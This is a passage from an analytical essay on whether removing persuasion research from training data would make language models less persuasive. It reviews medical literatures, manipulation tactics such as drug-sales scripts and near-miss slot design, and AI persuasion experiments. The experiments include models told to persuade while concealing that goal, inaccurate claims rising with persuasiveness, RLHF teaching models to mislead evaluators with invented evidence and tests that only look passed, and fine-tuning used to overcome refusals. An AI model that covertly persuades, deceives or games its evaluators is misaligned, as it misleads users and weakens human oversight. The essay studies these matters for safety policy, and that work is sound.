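Describing scientists as more or less certain can also change what readers think they know. Until November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, said on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. It then changed the website to say that studies "have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism" and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. No new scientific evidence prompted the change.

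Robert Böhm and colleagues compared the two versions in an experiment published in *Science* on April 30, 2026. They surveyed 2,989 US adults online. One group read the older version, another read the newer one, and a control group read neither. According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they agreed with statements about vaccines, science and government.

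People who read the newer statement thought side effects were more likely, worried more about vaccine safety, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less, according to *Communication from the US health authority CDC undermines trust in vaccinations*, an announcement from BNITM, the institute of one of the researchers. The older statement had the opposite effects. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) reports that the pattern did not depend on people's politics.

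The newer statement also made people more receptive to bad arguments. MON JRNL's *The CDC's New Messaging May Be Damaging Trust in Vaccines, Study Says* (2026), a repost of a TIME article, describes some of the questions used to test this. One was whether health authorities should deny a link only after ruling it out for every child with complete certainty, a standard no study could meet. Another was whether a single study suggesting harm was reason enough to doubt the many that found no serious risk.

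The experiment measured what people intended after reading a short text once, and intentions do not reliably predict whether people get vaccinated. The announcements report the direction of the effects but not their size, though the TIME article describes readers of the newer statement as only "a bit likelier" to believe that vaccines cause adverse effects. The results may also depend on how much people trusted the CDC at the time. In a poll reported by Scientific American, the share of Democrats who said they somewhat trusted its recommendations fell from 92% in 2025 to 34% in spring 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 63% to 67%.

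A more basic problem is that the newer statement both describes the science as uncertain and accuses health authorities of ignoring evidence. The accusation alone could have lowered trust in the CDC, so the experiment can't show what an honest statement of uncertainty would do. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) says the researchers want authorities to express uncertainty in proportion to the evidence and to test new messages before publishing them. It stresses that they are not arguing against openness about uncertainty.

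### Informing and misleading

The same findings can help a writer inform people fairly or mislead them. Suppose the stroke pill also raises the risk of serious bleeding from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Its maker could advertise that it "halves the risk of stroke, with only one extra case of bleeding per 1,000 people." A critic could reply that it "doubles the risk of serious bleeding and prevents only one stroke per 1,000 people." Both statements are accurate, but each uses a relative figure for one effect and an absolute figure for the other. Absolute figures for both effects would show readers that the pill causes as many serious bleeds as it prevents strokes.

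Drug companies have favored relative risk reduction, the more flattering format. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals* describes a Canadian study of advertisements aimed at doctors, 22 of which reported changes in patients' health. Half of these gave the relative risk reduction, and none gave the absolute reduction or the number needed to treat (NNT). About 40% included enough data for readers who knew how to calculate the missing figures.

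To describe a risk fairly, a writer mostly needs to add the missing facts. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends naming the group and the time span, as in "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes." Readers can use the same advice to check an advertisement's claim to halve a risk, asking what the risk was, for whom and over how long.

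An AI system trained without this research would still learn the misleading format. Root and Smeeth note that researchers most commonly report effects as ratios, so the system would encounter relative risks constantly in ordinary drug trials. Without the studies showing that relative risks make benefits look larger, it would be less able to recognize a misleading claim.

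## How much persuasion knowledge would stay in the medical literature?

Most of the persuasion knowledge in the medical literature would stay if a developer removed the five literatures covered so far. Those five probably account for no more than about 1% of medical papers, and much of what a persuader could use is elsewhere in medicine, for instance in psychotherapy research, experiments on slot machines and articles about how drug companies sell to doctors. The developer would mainly remove randomized evidence about which messages and programs change people's health behavior.

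### Counting by subject heading

PubMed is the obvious place to count papers on persuasion. It had about 36.6 million records in 2023, according to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE PubMed Production Statistics*, and more than 40 million by March 2025, according to LIMSWiki. Most of these records belong to MEDLINE, the part of PubMed that the library labels with subject headings from a fixed list. In principle, a developer could look up the headings that concern persuasion and count the papers under each.

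In practice, the list covers persuasion under several separate entries. The table draws on the National Library of Medicine's entries for *Persuasive Communication*, *Health Behavior*, *Medication Adherence* and *Motivational Interviewing*.

| Heading | Year introduced | Broader subject | Label for earlier papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive Communication | 1969 | Communication | Suggestion (1966–1968) |
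| Health Behavior | 1989 | Behavior | Attitude to Health (1969–1988) |
| Medication Adherence | 2009 | Health Behavior | Patient Compliance (1974–2008) |
| Motivational Interviewing | 2013 | Counseling | Nondirective Therapy (1996–2012) |

The heading Persuasive Communication is in the information science branch, alongside Advertising, Health Communication, Propaganda and Reminder Systems. The only narrower heading under it is Brainwashing. Someone who removed everything under Persuasive Communication would therefore miss a trial of pill reminders unless the library had also assigned that heading to the trial.

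Adding up the counts for each heading doesn't work either, because the headings overlap. CDEK's *Treatment Adherence and Compliance* shows adherence as a subdivision of Health Behavior, so a search for the broader heading normally also returns papers under the narrower one. A trial of motivational interviewing (MI) for people on HIV drugs could appear under three of the four headings in the table.

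Searching by heading also misses older work, because the National Library of Medicine does not usually relabel old papers when it adds a heading. MI was 30 years old when it got its own heading, so a search for that heading alone misses most of the earlier papers. For much of that time the library used the label Nondirective Therapy, although it now defines MI as a "directive" method.

### What a search catches and misses

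Researchers often search for words as well as headings, which catches more papers but also many irrelevant ones. *MEDLINE Search Strategy*, from around 2020, documents a search for Canadian research on drug costs and adherence. The search found 8,545 papers with Medication Adherence as a main topic and 54,949 under Patient Compliance. Adding every word that begins with "adheren", "complian" or "persisten" brought the total to 572,582. Those words also occur in papers about bacteria adhering to catheters, the compliance of stiff arteries and persistent infections. Limiting the results to costs and to Canada left 66 papers.

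A search of titles, abstracts and labels can also miss most of the papers that mention a subject. Blanc, Collet and colleagues (2014), in *Publication trends of shared decision making in 15 high impact medical journals*, searched the full text of 229,179 publications from 1996 to 2011 for mentions of shared decision making, in which doctor and patient choose a treatment together. After discarding tables of contents and other false hits, they had 1,285 articles. Searching for the same phrases in PubMed, which doesn't search full text, turned up 119. Most of the difference presumably comes from articles that mention the idea in passing, and a developer would have to decide whether to count those.

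Searches of different databases also return different papers. Taj, Klein and van Halteren (2019), in *Digital Health Behavior Change Technology*, looked for papers on apps and other technology meant to change health behavior. They found 317 papers in one database and 314 in another, for a total of 452 different papers. Only 179 were in both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from two overlapping catches, and the same formula gives 317 × 314 ÷ 179, or about 556 papers. By this estimate, both searches missed roughly 100 papers. The real number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the searches missed papers independently, and both are likely to miss an oddly worded paper.

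Yet Taj and colleagues kept only 118 of the 452 papers for their review after reading them more closely. A raw count can include many irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones.

### A rough estimate

There seems to be no published count of the five literatures together, but the available figures allow a rough estimate. Adherence is probably the largest of the five. OpenAlex, a free catalog of research, assigns 21,679 works to this topic, according to *Improving Patient Adherence to Medication Regimens*, and GeoKB gives almost the same figure for August 2024. That is equivalent to 0.06% of PubMed's 36.6 million records. The five literatures together can't be smaller than adherence alone, so 0.06% is a reasonable low estimate, though some of the adherence works may not be in PubMed.

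For a high estimate, we can assume that each of the other four literatures is as large as the one under Patient Compliance, which has 54,949 papers, and that none of the five overlap. The total would be 5 × 54,949, or about 275,000 papers, which is 1.0% of the 27.1 million records MEDLINE held in 2020.

The true share is probably well below 1%. MI has about 1,300 randomized trials, and even a very popular theory of health behavior has a fairly small literature. The Health Belief Model holds that people act on a health threat if they feel susceptible to it, consider it serious, and think the benefits of acting outweigh the barriers. *Behavior Change Theories and Models Within Health Belief Model Research* (Alamer, 2024) found 5,934 records on the model from five decades in the research database Scopus. Many of these would already be in the count because they deal with vaccination or adherence.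 But the estimate could be too low if the risk communication literature is much larger than it appears, or if the headings miss as many papers as Blanc's comparison suggests.

The share also depends on which journals a developer collects. In Blanc's study, shared decision making appeared in 0.09% of publications in *The Lancet* and 4.99% of those in the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. A collection weighted toward primary care would contain far more health behavior research than one weighted toward molecular biology.

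### Papers and usable knowledge

Removing 1% of the papers could remove much more or much less than 1% of the persuasion knowledge. Most papers on proteins contain none, so the five literatures must hold a far larger share of the knowledge than of the papers. But papers in these literatures also repeat one another heavily. The Health Belief Model has four main ideas, which a reader could learn from one good review. Thousands of surveys apply the model to topics such as breast cancer screening or COVID-19 vaccination in particular countries. They add facts about those populations but little about how to persuade anyone.

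Many papers also leave out information a persuader would need. Most of the papers Taj and colleagues reviewed did not report which behavior change techniques their apps used. Of the 1,285 publications Blanc examined, 64% were letters, editorials, narrative reviews and other non-research items. Only 97 reported a trial or similar test of an intervention.

An idea that appears in many papers is hard to filter out. Suppose 20 papers describe the same technique and a filter has a 95% chance of catching each one. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 papers, the chance is about 0.6%. A language model may need to see an idea several times to learn it well, so one surviving paper may not teach it much. Even so, a widely discussed technique is likely to survive in some form, while a result from a single large trial disappears if the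 filter catches the few papers that report it.

The amount of persuasion knowledge a filter removes therefore depends less on the number of papers than on whether the same knowledge appears elsewhere. Much of it also appears in fields that few people would think of as health behavior research.

### Therapists, hypnotists and warm acupuncturists

Psychotherapists work to change how people think and act, and PubMed covers their research in detail. In cognitive behavioral therapy, for example, patients practice new ways of thinking and acting between sessions. Kazantzis and colleagues (2017) reviewed how researchers check whether patients with anxiety or depression do this homework. They conclude in the abstract, included in *Sample records for substantially improves adherence*, that much of the process is still unmeasured. This review would be of little use to a manipulator, but other papers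 in the field contain case histories, session excerpts and advice on what to say when a patient resists. Psychotherapy research therefore contains at least as much information about conversational skill as the MI trials do.

Hypnosis is closer to what people imagine when they worry about manipulation. *A Randomized Clinical Trial of a Brief Hypnosis Intervention to Control Side Effects in Breast Surgery Patients* (Montgomery et al., 2007) assigned 200 women to 15 minutes with a psychologist before their operation. The psychologist hypnotized some of the women and listened with empathy to the others. The hypnosis group needed less sedative and reported less pain, nausea and fatigue. This is good evidence that suggestion can change what people feel, and it is also an example of conversational skill. It is probably less usable for manipulation than an MI transcript, because the women wanted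 the help and knew they were being hypnotized.

Placebo research is more useful to a manipulator, because it shows how a clinician's manner affects people who get no active treatment. In *Components of Placebo Effect*, Kaptchuk and colleagues (2008) gave sham acupuncture to people with irritable bowel syndrome. One group's practitioner said very little. Another group's practitioner asked about their lives, listened actively, expressed sympathy, paused in thoughtful silence and conveyed confidence in the treatment. After three weeks, 62% of the second group reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of the first and 28% of people on a waiting list.

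The 18-point gap between the two practitioners is far larger than any difference between wordings in the American vaccine megastudies. The comparison is loose, because the patients rated their own symptoms and nobody measured whether their behavior changed. Still, the article describes how to make a worthless treatment feel convincing in enough detail for someone to imitate. It is more useful for manipulation than most of the studies a filter would remove, and a filter that searched for the five subjects would probably miss it.

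The largest source of conversational skill is probably the literature on teaching doctors to talk to patients. *Communication Skills in Medical Education and Practice* counted 14,829 publications on it from 2000 to mid-2025, more than ten times the number of MI trials. *Bibliometric analysis of oncology communication from 1976 to 2025* (Traba Outes, Gómez-Carmona and Galiano-Coronil, 2026) examined 949 documents on cancer care alone. Some of this work deals directly with persuasion, such as a study listed in *Sample records for handy interactive persuasive* of how physicians establish their authority when a patient disagrees with them. These papers are mostly about honest communication, and many only describe how to teach or assess it, so they would help a manipulator less per paper than the placebo trial. But there are many of them, and removing them would also remove advice on how to break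 bad news.

### Asking for consent

Medical researchers need people to agree to take part in trials, and they study how to ask. In the ProtecT study, British men with prostate cancer were asked to let chance decide between surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring. Many refused at first. Donovan and colleagues (2002), in *Improving Design and Conduct of Randomised Trials by Embedding Them in Qualitative Research*, recorded the appointments and found that some of the staff's terms put men off. Some men, for instance, took "watchful waiting" to mean that doctors would do nothing while they died. Staff changed how they described the options and replaced this term with "active monitoring". The share of men who agreed to randomization rose from about 40% to 70%.

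This finding shows both what works and how to conduct the conversation. The new words described the monitoring more accurately, so the change helped men understand the choice. But someone who wanted to hide something could just as effectively record conversations, find the words that make people refuse, and replace them. That makes the method more usable than a typical vaccine trial, which gives the winning wording but doesn't explain how to find another. The result is less certain, however, because the researchers compared consent before and after the changes without a control group.

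Requests for organ donation are a harder case, since staff approach relatives who have just learned that someone is dying or dead. In the ACRE trial (2009), British researchers tested whether relatives would agree more often if a transplant coordinator joined the doctor who made the request. Relatives consented in 57 of 100 cases with a coordinator and in 62 of 101 without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A manipulator would learn little from this trial. Other studies of such requests look at timing, who should ask, and what families worry about, and these could help someone pressure grieving people. Little of this research exists, but it studies unusually vulnerable people, so in that respect it is more dangerous than research on flu shot reminders.

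### Products and sales forces

Some medical research describes persuasion meant to harm its audience, or at least to profit from them. Public health researchers study these methods so that others can stop them, but their articles also explain how the methods work.

Slot machines often show near-misses, such as two cherries and a third just above the line. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Luke Clark and colleagues had volunteers play a simplified slot machine. The volunteers found near-misses less pleasant than clear losses, but near-misses increased their desire to keep playing, at least when they had chosen their own symbol. A designer could use this finding to keep people doing something they aren't enjoying. None of the five literatures offers many findings like this. A flu shot reminder, for example, mostly helps people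 do what they already intended to do. Using the near-miss finding requires control of the game, so it would be less useful to a chatbot that can only talk.

Research on drug marketing contains more knowledge about adapting persuasion to individuals. In *Following the Script* (2007), the physician Adriane Fugh-Berman and the former drug salesman Shahram Ahari explain how sales representatives win over doctors. Representatives look around the office for a tennis racket, a novel or a religious symbol that could start a friendship. They sort doctors into types and use a different approach for each. With a skeptical doctor, a representative might bring a journal article that contradicts the doctor's doubts, then play dumb and ask the doctor to explain it. The doctor then makes the case for the drug, much as a client in motivational interviewing makes the case for change.

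This article may be the most usable work in this inventory. It is short, free to read, and explicit about which tactics to use on which kind of person, and it covers both conversational skill and the use of personal details. Readers have to take Ahari's word that the tactics work, because the article isn't an experiment. But drug companies track what doctors prescribe, so they have a good idea of whether their money is well spent.

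Lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to release millions of internal documents, which researchers have studied ever since. Ling and Glantz (2002), in *Why and How the Tobacco Industry Sells Cigarettes to Young Adults*, found that companies saw becoming a regular smoker as a series of stages that could last until age 25. They designed marketing to carry people through each stage, not only to get teenagers to try a cigarette. The article describes what the companies thought worked and which moments in life make people easier to influence. In one respect it is more usable for manipulation than adherence research, because the companies were trying to build a habit that many smokers would later regret, while an adherence program tries to build one that patients have at least nominally accepted.

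Studies of food advertising are similar but less detailed. According to one abstract in *Sample records for persuasive marketing techniques*, the programs most popular with children carried 3.3 unhealthy-food advertisements an hour that offered a gift or other premium, compared with 0.2 in the programs most popular with adults. These figures show how often advertisers use such offers, but not how well the offers work.

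### Hostile messages and brain scans

Researchers who study opposition to vaccines have to describe the arguments they want to counter. Anna Kata (2012), in *Anti-vaccine Activists, Web 2.0, and the Postmodern Paradigm*, cataloged common tactics, such as moving to a new theory of harm when evidence refutes the old one, and stock phrases such as "I'm not anti-vaccine, I'm pro-safe vaccine". The catalog consists mostly of claims used as arguments, many of them false or misleading, which a propagandist could copy without any skill. Kata didn't measure how many people the tactics persuade, so a manipulator couldn't use the article to predict how well they would work. It would still be more useful than a trial of reminders to someone who wants to turn people against vaccines.

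The medical literature even covers political extremism. The same listing includes Bhui and Ibrahim's (2013) study of persuasion on jihadist websites, which a search for health behavior would probably miss.

Brain imaging is less usable for manipulation than the text message trials, although it looks like the most alarming item on the list. Skladany's proposed ban covers neuroscience as well as behavioral economics. In *Predicting Persuasion-Induced Behavior Change from the Brain* (2010), Emily Falk and colleagues scanned 20 people while they looked at messages about sunscreen. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex helped predict who would use more sunscreen over the following week. It explained about 23% of the variation between people beyond what their stated attitudes and intentions explained. With only 20 people, the finding is imprecise, and a persuader would need a scanner to use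 it.

Much of the surrounding research is even further from persuasion. *Navigating the complex terrain of motivated behavior* collected 3,153 neuroscience publications on motivation, of which only 1,150 had "human" among their index keywords. Ordinary psychology in the same database is more practical. An abstract by Malaviya and Brendl (2014), listed in *Sample records for perceived message effectiveness*, describes earlier evidence that messages persuade better when they match a person's focus, either on what they hope to gain or on what they want to avoid.

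### Are the randomized trials irreplaceable?

A defender of filtering could accept this inventory and still argue that the removed trials provide evidence the remaining sources lack. Tobacco documents show what executives believed, and Ahari describes what salespeople did, but neither shows what would have happened without the marketing. Only trials that randomly assign people to messages and record what they do can show what works, and those trials are in the five literatures.

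Medical journals also contain persuasion findings from outside health behavior and health communication research. Researchers can count how many people sign up for a trial or agree to donate a relative's organs, and some have randomized how they ask, as in the ACRE trial. *Strategies to Improve Recruitment to Randomised Trials* (Treweek et al., 2018) reviewed 68 studies with more than 74,000 people. Telephoning people who hadn't answered a letter raised recruitment by about 6 percentage points, so a reader of medical journals could learn that reminders work even without any vaccine trials. Telling people which treatment they would get, instead of keeping it secret, raised recruitment by about 10 points.

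A weaker version of the claim is right. Nothing else in medicine is nearly as large as the megastudies, and only very large trials can reliably detect small differences between messages. The five literatures also contain most of the evidence about what fails. Without the CVS trial, for instance, a persuader might spend heavily on free rides. A system that learned about persuasion only from Ahari, tobacco executives and vaccine opponents would probably overestimate how easy people are to influence.

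But this unique knowledge isn't very useful to a manipulator, because the differences between messages in the CVS trial were so small. A persuader with a large audience can also test messages on it directly, as online advertisers do. Someone talking to one person gains little from such a small average difference and would do better with Kaptchuk's description of a reassuring practitioner.

### The four parts of persuasion knowledge

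Filtering would largely remove only one part of this knowledge, the findings about what works. It would remove nearly all the large trials of vaccine messages, along with most trials of adherence programs and the experiments on how to present a risk. Randomized studies of recruitment, placebo treatment and psychotherapy would remain, as would the gambling experiments. An AI system would still learn that reminders, trust and a confident manner help, but it would know much less about how large the effects are in health care and which plausible ideas fail.

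Most of the conversational skill would stay, because the literature on psychotherapy and doctors' communication is much larger than the literature on MI. Removing MI manuals and transcripts would take away the clearest instructions for drawing out change talk, but a reader could still learn to listen, reflect and build trust.

Knowledge of the particular person would hardly change, because it doesn't come from journals. Journals do offer advice on how to use personal details, but the most explicit example here, Fugh-Berman and Ahari's article, isn't health behavior research.

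Almost all the facts that serve as arguments would stay, because a biomedical system needs them. Without risk communication research, the system might present them less clearly.

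## Where does a language model's persuasiveness come from?

Withholding research on persuasion can make a language model less persuasive only if the model would have learned to persuade from that research. It could also learn from human feedback in post-training, from the facts it can use as arguments, or from ordinary text, which is full of people arguing, selling and pleading.

A finished model has learned from all of these sources. To separate their effects, researchers can change one stage of training or one instruction and measure how much the model then shifts people's opinions. The largest experiments of this kind are about politics rather than health.

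### What makes a model more persuasive?

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a model, and rated the policy again. The researchers used 707 policy positions, including that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. They instructed the model to win the person over to an assigned position without admitting that this was the goal. A control group mostly chatted with a model about something nonpolitical, such as dogs or office work. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference, in points, between the two groups' final ratings.

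The average conversation took nine minutes, and the average effect was about 9 points. GPT-4o moved people 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word message, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later. However, *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes other results in which deep conversations with a bot did no better than a single basic argument.

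The researchers then looked at what made some models more persuasive than others, starting with scale, the amount of computation used in pretraining. When they gave models of different sizes the same simple post-training, a tenfold increase in scale added 1.83 points. Among commercial models, which companies post-train in their own ways, larger scale had no reliable effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this gap to post-training, though outsiders can't see exactly what OpenAI changed.

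The researchers also tried two ways of making models more persuasive. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate chosen examples, in this case about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other method used a reward model, a second model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the person saw only the one predicted to shift their opinion most.

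Supervised training did not significantly change persuasiveness, but the reward model added 2.32 points. It raised a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

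The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made, mostly with an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of two professionals. The table shows how each change affected persuasion and accuracy.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the scale, same post-training | +1.83 | +5.0 |
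| Supervised training on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.9 |
| Reward model picks each reply (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −5 to −28, depending on the model |
| Instruction to use made-up facts as well | −0.73, not significant | −2.5 |

Accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose, but greater scale improved both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make facts up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It's more likely that accuracy fell because a model instructed or trained to produce many claims runs out of good ones. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, conversations moved people by 15.9 points,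 and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

### Facts and psychological techniques

The instruction to use facts was one of eight prompts that the researchers assigned at random. It told the model to lead with its strongest evidence, focus on things the person was unlikely to know, and cite studies and experts. The simplest prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others described techniques from persuasion research, such as telling stories or showing that other people agree.

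Models with the information prompt moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models with the plain prompt. The next-best prompt gained only 1.37 points over the plain prompt. Two of the psychological prompts, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did significantly worse than the plain prompt. Moral reframing presents a position as serving values the person already holds. In deep canvassing, political campaigners listen at length before they argue.

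The deep canvassing prompt resembles motivational interviewing. It told the model to ask open questions, reflect back what the person said, validate their feelings, and help them think their way to new conclusions. The prompt did not beat a bare request to be persuasive, which suggests that this technique is not the most powerful persuasion knowledge a model could have. But the test was not entirely fair to motivational interviewing, which is meant for people who have mixed feelings about a habit of their own. A model that spends several turns listening also has less time to argue in a nine-minute chat, and current models may be bad at the technique.

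Factual claims seem to have made much of the difference. With the information prompt, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions they tested. People may not have weighed all these claims, since a dense, confident reply can impress someone who checks none of it. Still, the result fits O'Keefe and Hoeken's review of messages by human writers, in which including more evidence was one of only two choices that consistently made messages more persuasive.

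The effect of the information prompt varies among newer models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same information prompt on seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models argued about the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants, and the researchers measured how many people ended up on the chatbot's side. Averaged over all models, the information prompt did no better than a plain request. In the second experiment, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0.

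To find out why, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how much people were persuaded. Urging people to do something, such as call a state representative, had the strongest relationship, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when given only the plain instruction. This is weak evidence that calls to action persuade, because a chatbot may suggest a phone call mainly to people who are already being persuaded. But the instruction to stick to evidence clearly removed some way GPT-5 had of persuading people.

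In a 2025 study of AI and voters, Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts another way, by forbidding the model to use them. They concluded that facts and evidence matter to AI persuasion. Chen and colleagues object that the ban may simply make a model worse at conversation. Both could be right. Facts are a large part of how many models persuade, but some newer models do at least as well without being told to rely on them.

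### Can examples teach a model to persuade?

A smaller experiment reached the opposite conclusion about supervised training. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read short texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny, and rate their views before and after each one. The researchers assigned each person to one of five conditions:

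- neutral texts
- texts by a small Llama model trained on web pages that promote conspiracy theories
- texts by the same model after supervised training on persuasive arguments
- texts by that model after a further stage of preference optimization
- texts by GPT-4

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better answer in each pair more likely. Here each pair consisted of two arguments for the same claim, one of which had persuaded people more. The conspiracy pages were included because the original model refused to make texts more persuasive, even in a version altered to refuse less. Training on these pages overcame the refusals.

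Supervised training on arguments increased the average change in opinion by 73% over the conspiracy-trained model, an effect size (*d*) of 0.30. Preference optimization added almost nothing (0.03), and GPT-4 did no better than the neutral texts (−0.01).

The results on supervised training conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams started from different models. Hackenburg's Llama models had already been trained on 100,000 ordinary conversations and had instructions to persuade. Dalmiere's comparison model had just been trained on conspiracy pages, with instructions to write its honest opinion. Training on persuasive arguments may have taught it little more than to argue clearly for a given claim, which Hackenburg's models could already do.

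The training examples also differed. Hackenburg's team chose conversations after which people changed their ratings more than their background and starting views would predict. People change their ratings for many reasons, so some of these were probably unremarkable conversations with agreeable participants. A model trained to imitate them would sound like the models that produced them, which were often about as persuasive as it already was.

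Dalmiere's null result for preference optimization is also compatible with the success of Hackenburg's reward model. Both methods learn from how much arguments persuaded people, but Dalmiere's team took its preference pairs from the same collection of arguments it had used for supervised training, so there may have been little left to learn. Hackenburg's reward model learned from tens of thousands of conversations and chose among new replies to a particular person.

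Hackenburg's study deserves more weight where the two conflict. Dalmiere's team had about 170 people per condition, too few to rule out a modest benefit from preference optimization. The team also tested only one small model besides GPT-4 and did not publish its analysis plan in advance. Dalmiere's GPT-4 result is also odd, since a single message by the later GPT-4o moved Hackenburg's participants by 6.1 points. But Hackenburg's study is limited too, because its participants were paid and rated their own opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot outside a survey.

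For anyone considering a filter, the contents of the training sets matter more than this disagreement. One study used recorded conversations as its persuasive training material, and the other used written arguments. Both teams produced a more persuasive system without adding research papers on persuasion.

### Learning what people approve of

A developer can also make a model more convincing by accident when using people's ratings of its answers in post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these ratings, and the developer then trains the original model to get higher scores from the reward model. The goal is better answers, but people sometimes approve of wrong ones.

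Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this matters in practice. One model answered questions about long passages, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Another model wrote programs, which evaluators had ten minutes to check. The researchers compared the first model before and after RLHF, and the second before and after training on a simple automatic test that mimicked how people check code.

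After training, evaluators' approval of the model's answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. When the reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, they accepted 41% of the model's answers before training and 65% after, on questions it got wrong both times. In programming, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 18 points.

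The trained models learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to make arguments with subtle flaws. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the simple tests people tend to try but failed others. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. This resembles the hypothetical transit network case, where a system with information about its reviewers' preferences gets bad designs past them. In Wen's experiment, that information came from the feedback itself.

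The experiment shows that post-training alone can make a model more convincing. But the models were small and the evaluators had little time, so a careful reviewer with good tools would do better. Accepting a wrong answer about a story is also different from changing one's politics or taking up a drug.

Human raters may not be necessary for training a persuasive model. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained a very small Llama model by having it argue with another language model and rewarding it when the listener moved toward its position. The topics came from debate websites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the collection of arguments that Dalmiere's team also used. The small model became about as good as much larger ones at persuading the listener, and it also did better with listener models it had not trained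 against. Its success with people is unknown because the 45 human participants only judged whether a listener model's reactions in written transcripts were reasonable.

### Was the ability there all along?

A defender of filtering can reply that post-training only draws out what a model learned in pretraining. A few thousand conversations can't teach a model to argue about tuition fees if it doesn't already know English, what tuition is, and how people argue. On this view, the experiments above show how to draw out persuasion knowledge a model already has, and removing that knowledge before training would leave less to draw out.

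There is good evidence for the first part of this. Hackenburg's reward model only picked from replies that the persuading model had already drafted and didn't change the model itself, so the model must already have been able to write the winning replies. The effect of scale also supports this, because those models had the same post-training and differed in their pretraining.

But being able to write a persuasive reply is different from knowing which reply will persuade. The small Llama model produced at least 12 drafts but couldn't reliably pick the best one. The reward model could, because it had learned from people's measured reactions. Of the four parts of persuasion knowledge, pretraining supplied the conversational skill and the facts, while the reward model supplied findings about what works. The vaccine megastudies offer the same kind of findings, but the researchers got theirs without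 using any journals, by running their own conversations and recording what happened.

The objection also doesn't show that behavioral research was the part of pretraining that mattered. Pretraining text includes novels, court transcripts, advertisements, religious tracts and billions of online arguments. The five literatures covered earlier make up perhaps 1% of medical papers at most, and medical papers are only a small part of what a general model learns from. A small source can still matter a lot if it is unusually clear. The results with psychological prompts are only weak evidence against that possibility, because each prompt spelled out its technique, so even a model not trained on the research could have followed it. A model given only the plain instruction may also have already been using what it learned from the literature.

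So the objection is right that persuasiveness starts in pretraining, but these studies don't show which text it comes from. Hackenburg and colleagues compared models that differed in scale, and Dalmiere and colleagues changed only the later stages of training. Neither team removed a subject from pretraining and tested the resulting model on people.

### The missing experiment

The direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with and without the behavioral literature and compare how well they persuade people. This would require at least three models. The first would be trained on a full collection of text, and the second on the same collection without research on health behavior, persuasion and related psychology. The third would be trained on the collection without an equal amount of unrelated text, such as papers on soil chemistry, to control for the possibility that training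 on less text makes a model slightly worse at everything.

Researchers would have to train each version several times from different random starting points, because even models trained on the same text can differ by chance. With only one model of each version, they couldn't distinguish a chance difference from an effect of the filter. They would also need to check that the filter had worked, for example by asking the models to explain loss aversion or continue a counseling session. Finally, they would need to check that the filtered models knew as much biology as the others.

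Each version would then get the same two kinds of post-training. One would teach it only to hold a conversation, and the other would also train it to persuade, using a reward model like Hackenburg's. This would show whether any disadvantage from filtering remains after a model has had the chance to learn from people's reactions.

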